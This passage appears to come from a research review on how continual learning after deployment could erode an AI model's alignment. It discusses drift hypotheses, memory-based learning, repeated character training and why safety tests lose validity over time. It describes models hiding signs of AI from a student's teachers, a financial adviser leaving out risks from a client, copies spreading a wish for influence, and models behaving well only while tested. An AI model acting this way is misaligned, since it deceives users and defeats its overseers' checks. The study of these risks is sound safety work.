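- Llama 8B became steadier, while its score on a science test jumped by 12 points, dipped and returned to near its starting level. The researchers had compressed this model to fit their hardware and had only five measurements of it.

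Amaral and Aschheim conclude that consolidation is rapid and that its side effects depend on model size and numerical precision. The data support the first conclusion better than the second. Gemma returned to its starting point, which is the opposite of locking in. The measure is also flawed, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score. Most importantly, the experiment didn't test whether the new persona would survive later training on something else, which the paper lists as a prediction.

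### Learning after release

In all of these laboratory experiments, researchers chose the training data. A model that kept learning after deployment would learn from whatever its users gave it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people whose jobs change them, such as a professional who becomes less honest about time after years of billing by the hour. It cites an experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The agent learned this by getting better at its job, without anyone attacking it.

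The same analysis describes two other ways values might change. One is value systematization, in which a model reorganises its goals by reflecting on them. The other is the spread of values between copies of a model that share a memory or weight updates. A copy that wanted influence would have a reason to pass that value on, but one that liked tidy code might not. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* adds that the three could compound. A model might pick up a bad habit in one kind of task, generalise it into a lasting goal and then spread it to other copies.

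The danger of continued learning depends on the form it takes. Updates are bounded if they can move the model only a limited distance from the version its developers tested, and legible if people can read what the model has learned. Updates can be both when the model's weights are frozen and it learns by writing to a text memory. Suppose a model that advises investors writes itself a note: "This client is happier when I leave out the risks." An inspector can find the note and delete it, and the model goes back to its earlier behaviour.

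This is probably the cleanest way developers have today to separate values from new knowledge, since most of the values stay in the frozen weights and the new knowledge goes into a file. But the file can still change what the model pursues, as the note to the adviser does. Files are also easier to copy than weights, so bad notes could spread more easily. Byrnes doubts that text is enough for the most ambitious work. People have invented field after field since 30,000 BC, each building on the last, and he thinks a model could not do the same if everything new had to stay in its input. According to the analysis, the hardest research may indeed need unbounded changes to the weights, and companies will probably keep such systems mostly internal unless competition pushes them toward release.

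For models whose weights do change, it suggests repeating their character training, the part of training that gives an assistant its personality and principles. It mentions a protocol by Jackson and colleagues in which a model gets a small amount of this training every day before it goes back to work. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), likewise treats continual alignment as a separate stage, alongside the continual updating of knowledge.

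There is some indirect evidence that this could work. In the reinforcement-learning test by Kaczér and colleagues, adding batches of well-behaved answers between batches of mathematics didn't make the model learn mathematics any less well. They didn't measure whether its values stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the positions of Bhatia's models, so a short daily session might reverse a day's drift, although a day's work might also reverse the session's effect. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a hope for character training that would be hard to override, even by fine-tuning the weights directly. Outsiders can't easily judge how close developers are to this, because published research had hardly explored character training by the middle of 2026, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026).

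Repeated correction might also favour faults that escape notice. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider the hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally drift into misalignment after enough changes, even if its developers keep correcting it with the same imperfect tests. Each correction removes only the faults that the tests can find, so the others build up. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, the aligned share fell with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it fell about as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. Drift slowed because the tests removed the agents that changed fastest. With different assumptions about the starting population, much more misalignment built up before drift slowed.

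Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned two real models without selecting for alignment. Llama 70B hardly drifted, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current models, and guess that it will be either wrong or harmless for later ones.

### Safety tests that expire

Whatever causes the changes, they make earlier safety tests less informative, because those tests were designed for a model that does not change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malware and passes its tests. After release, some users object to its refusals, and most of them are security professionals with good reasons. The assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. Each lesson is reasonable,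 but the original test report no longer describes accurately how the assistant handles these requests.

Testing the assistant continuously would help, but it would also learn from the tests. It might learn to recognise them and behave more carefully only while being tested.

One proposal from the Oxford group, a drift bound, would require new tests whenever a model had moved too far from the version that passed. Ngo has warned about judging change by how far the weights have moved, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that emergent misalignment can arise from a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest changes engineers make to a model's weights. The bound would therefore also have to cover changes in the model's answers to questions that bring out its values.

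The group also suggests building models with stable components for safety and plastic ones for learning. It notes that current models have no such separation, and the results of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that developers couldn't easily add it afterwards. They would have to design it in from the start, and nobody has yet shown that a capable language model can work that way.

Researchers could also check the mechanisms behind a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. If they knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates, and might notice a mechanism weakening while the model still passed its other tests. But current methods describe a fixed network, and they can mislead even there. Nadaf edited the weights of a finished model to remove the persona directions, then measured the edited model's activity.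 About 97% of the persona structure was back inside the space that the edit had cleared, and bringing out the bad behaviour took no more stimulation than before.
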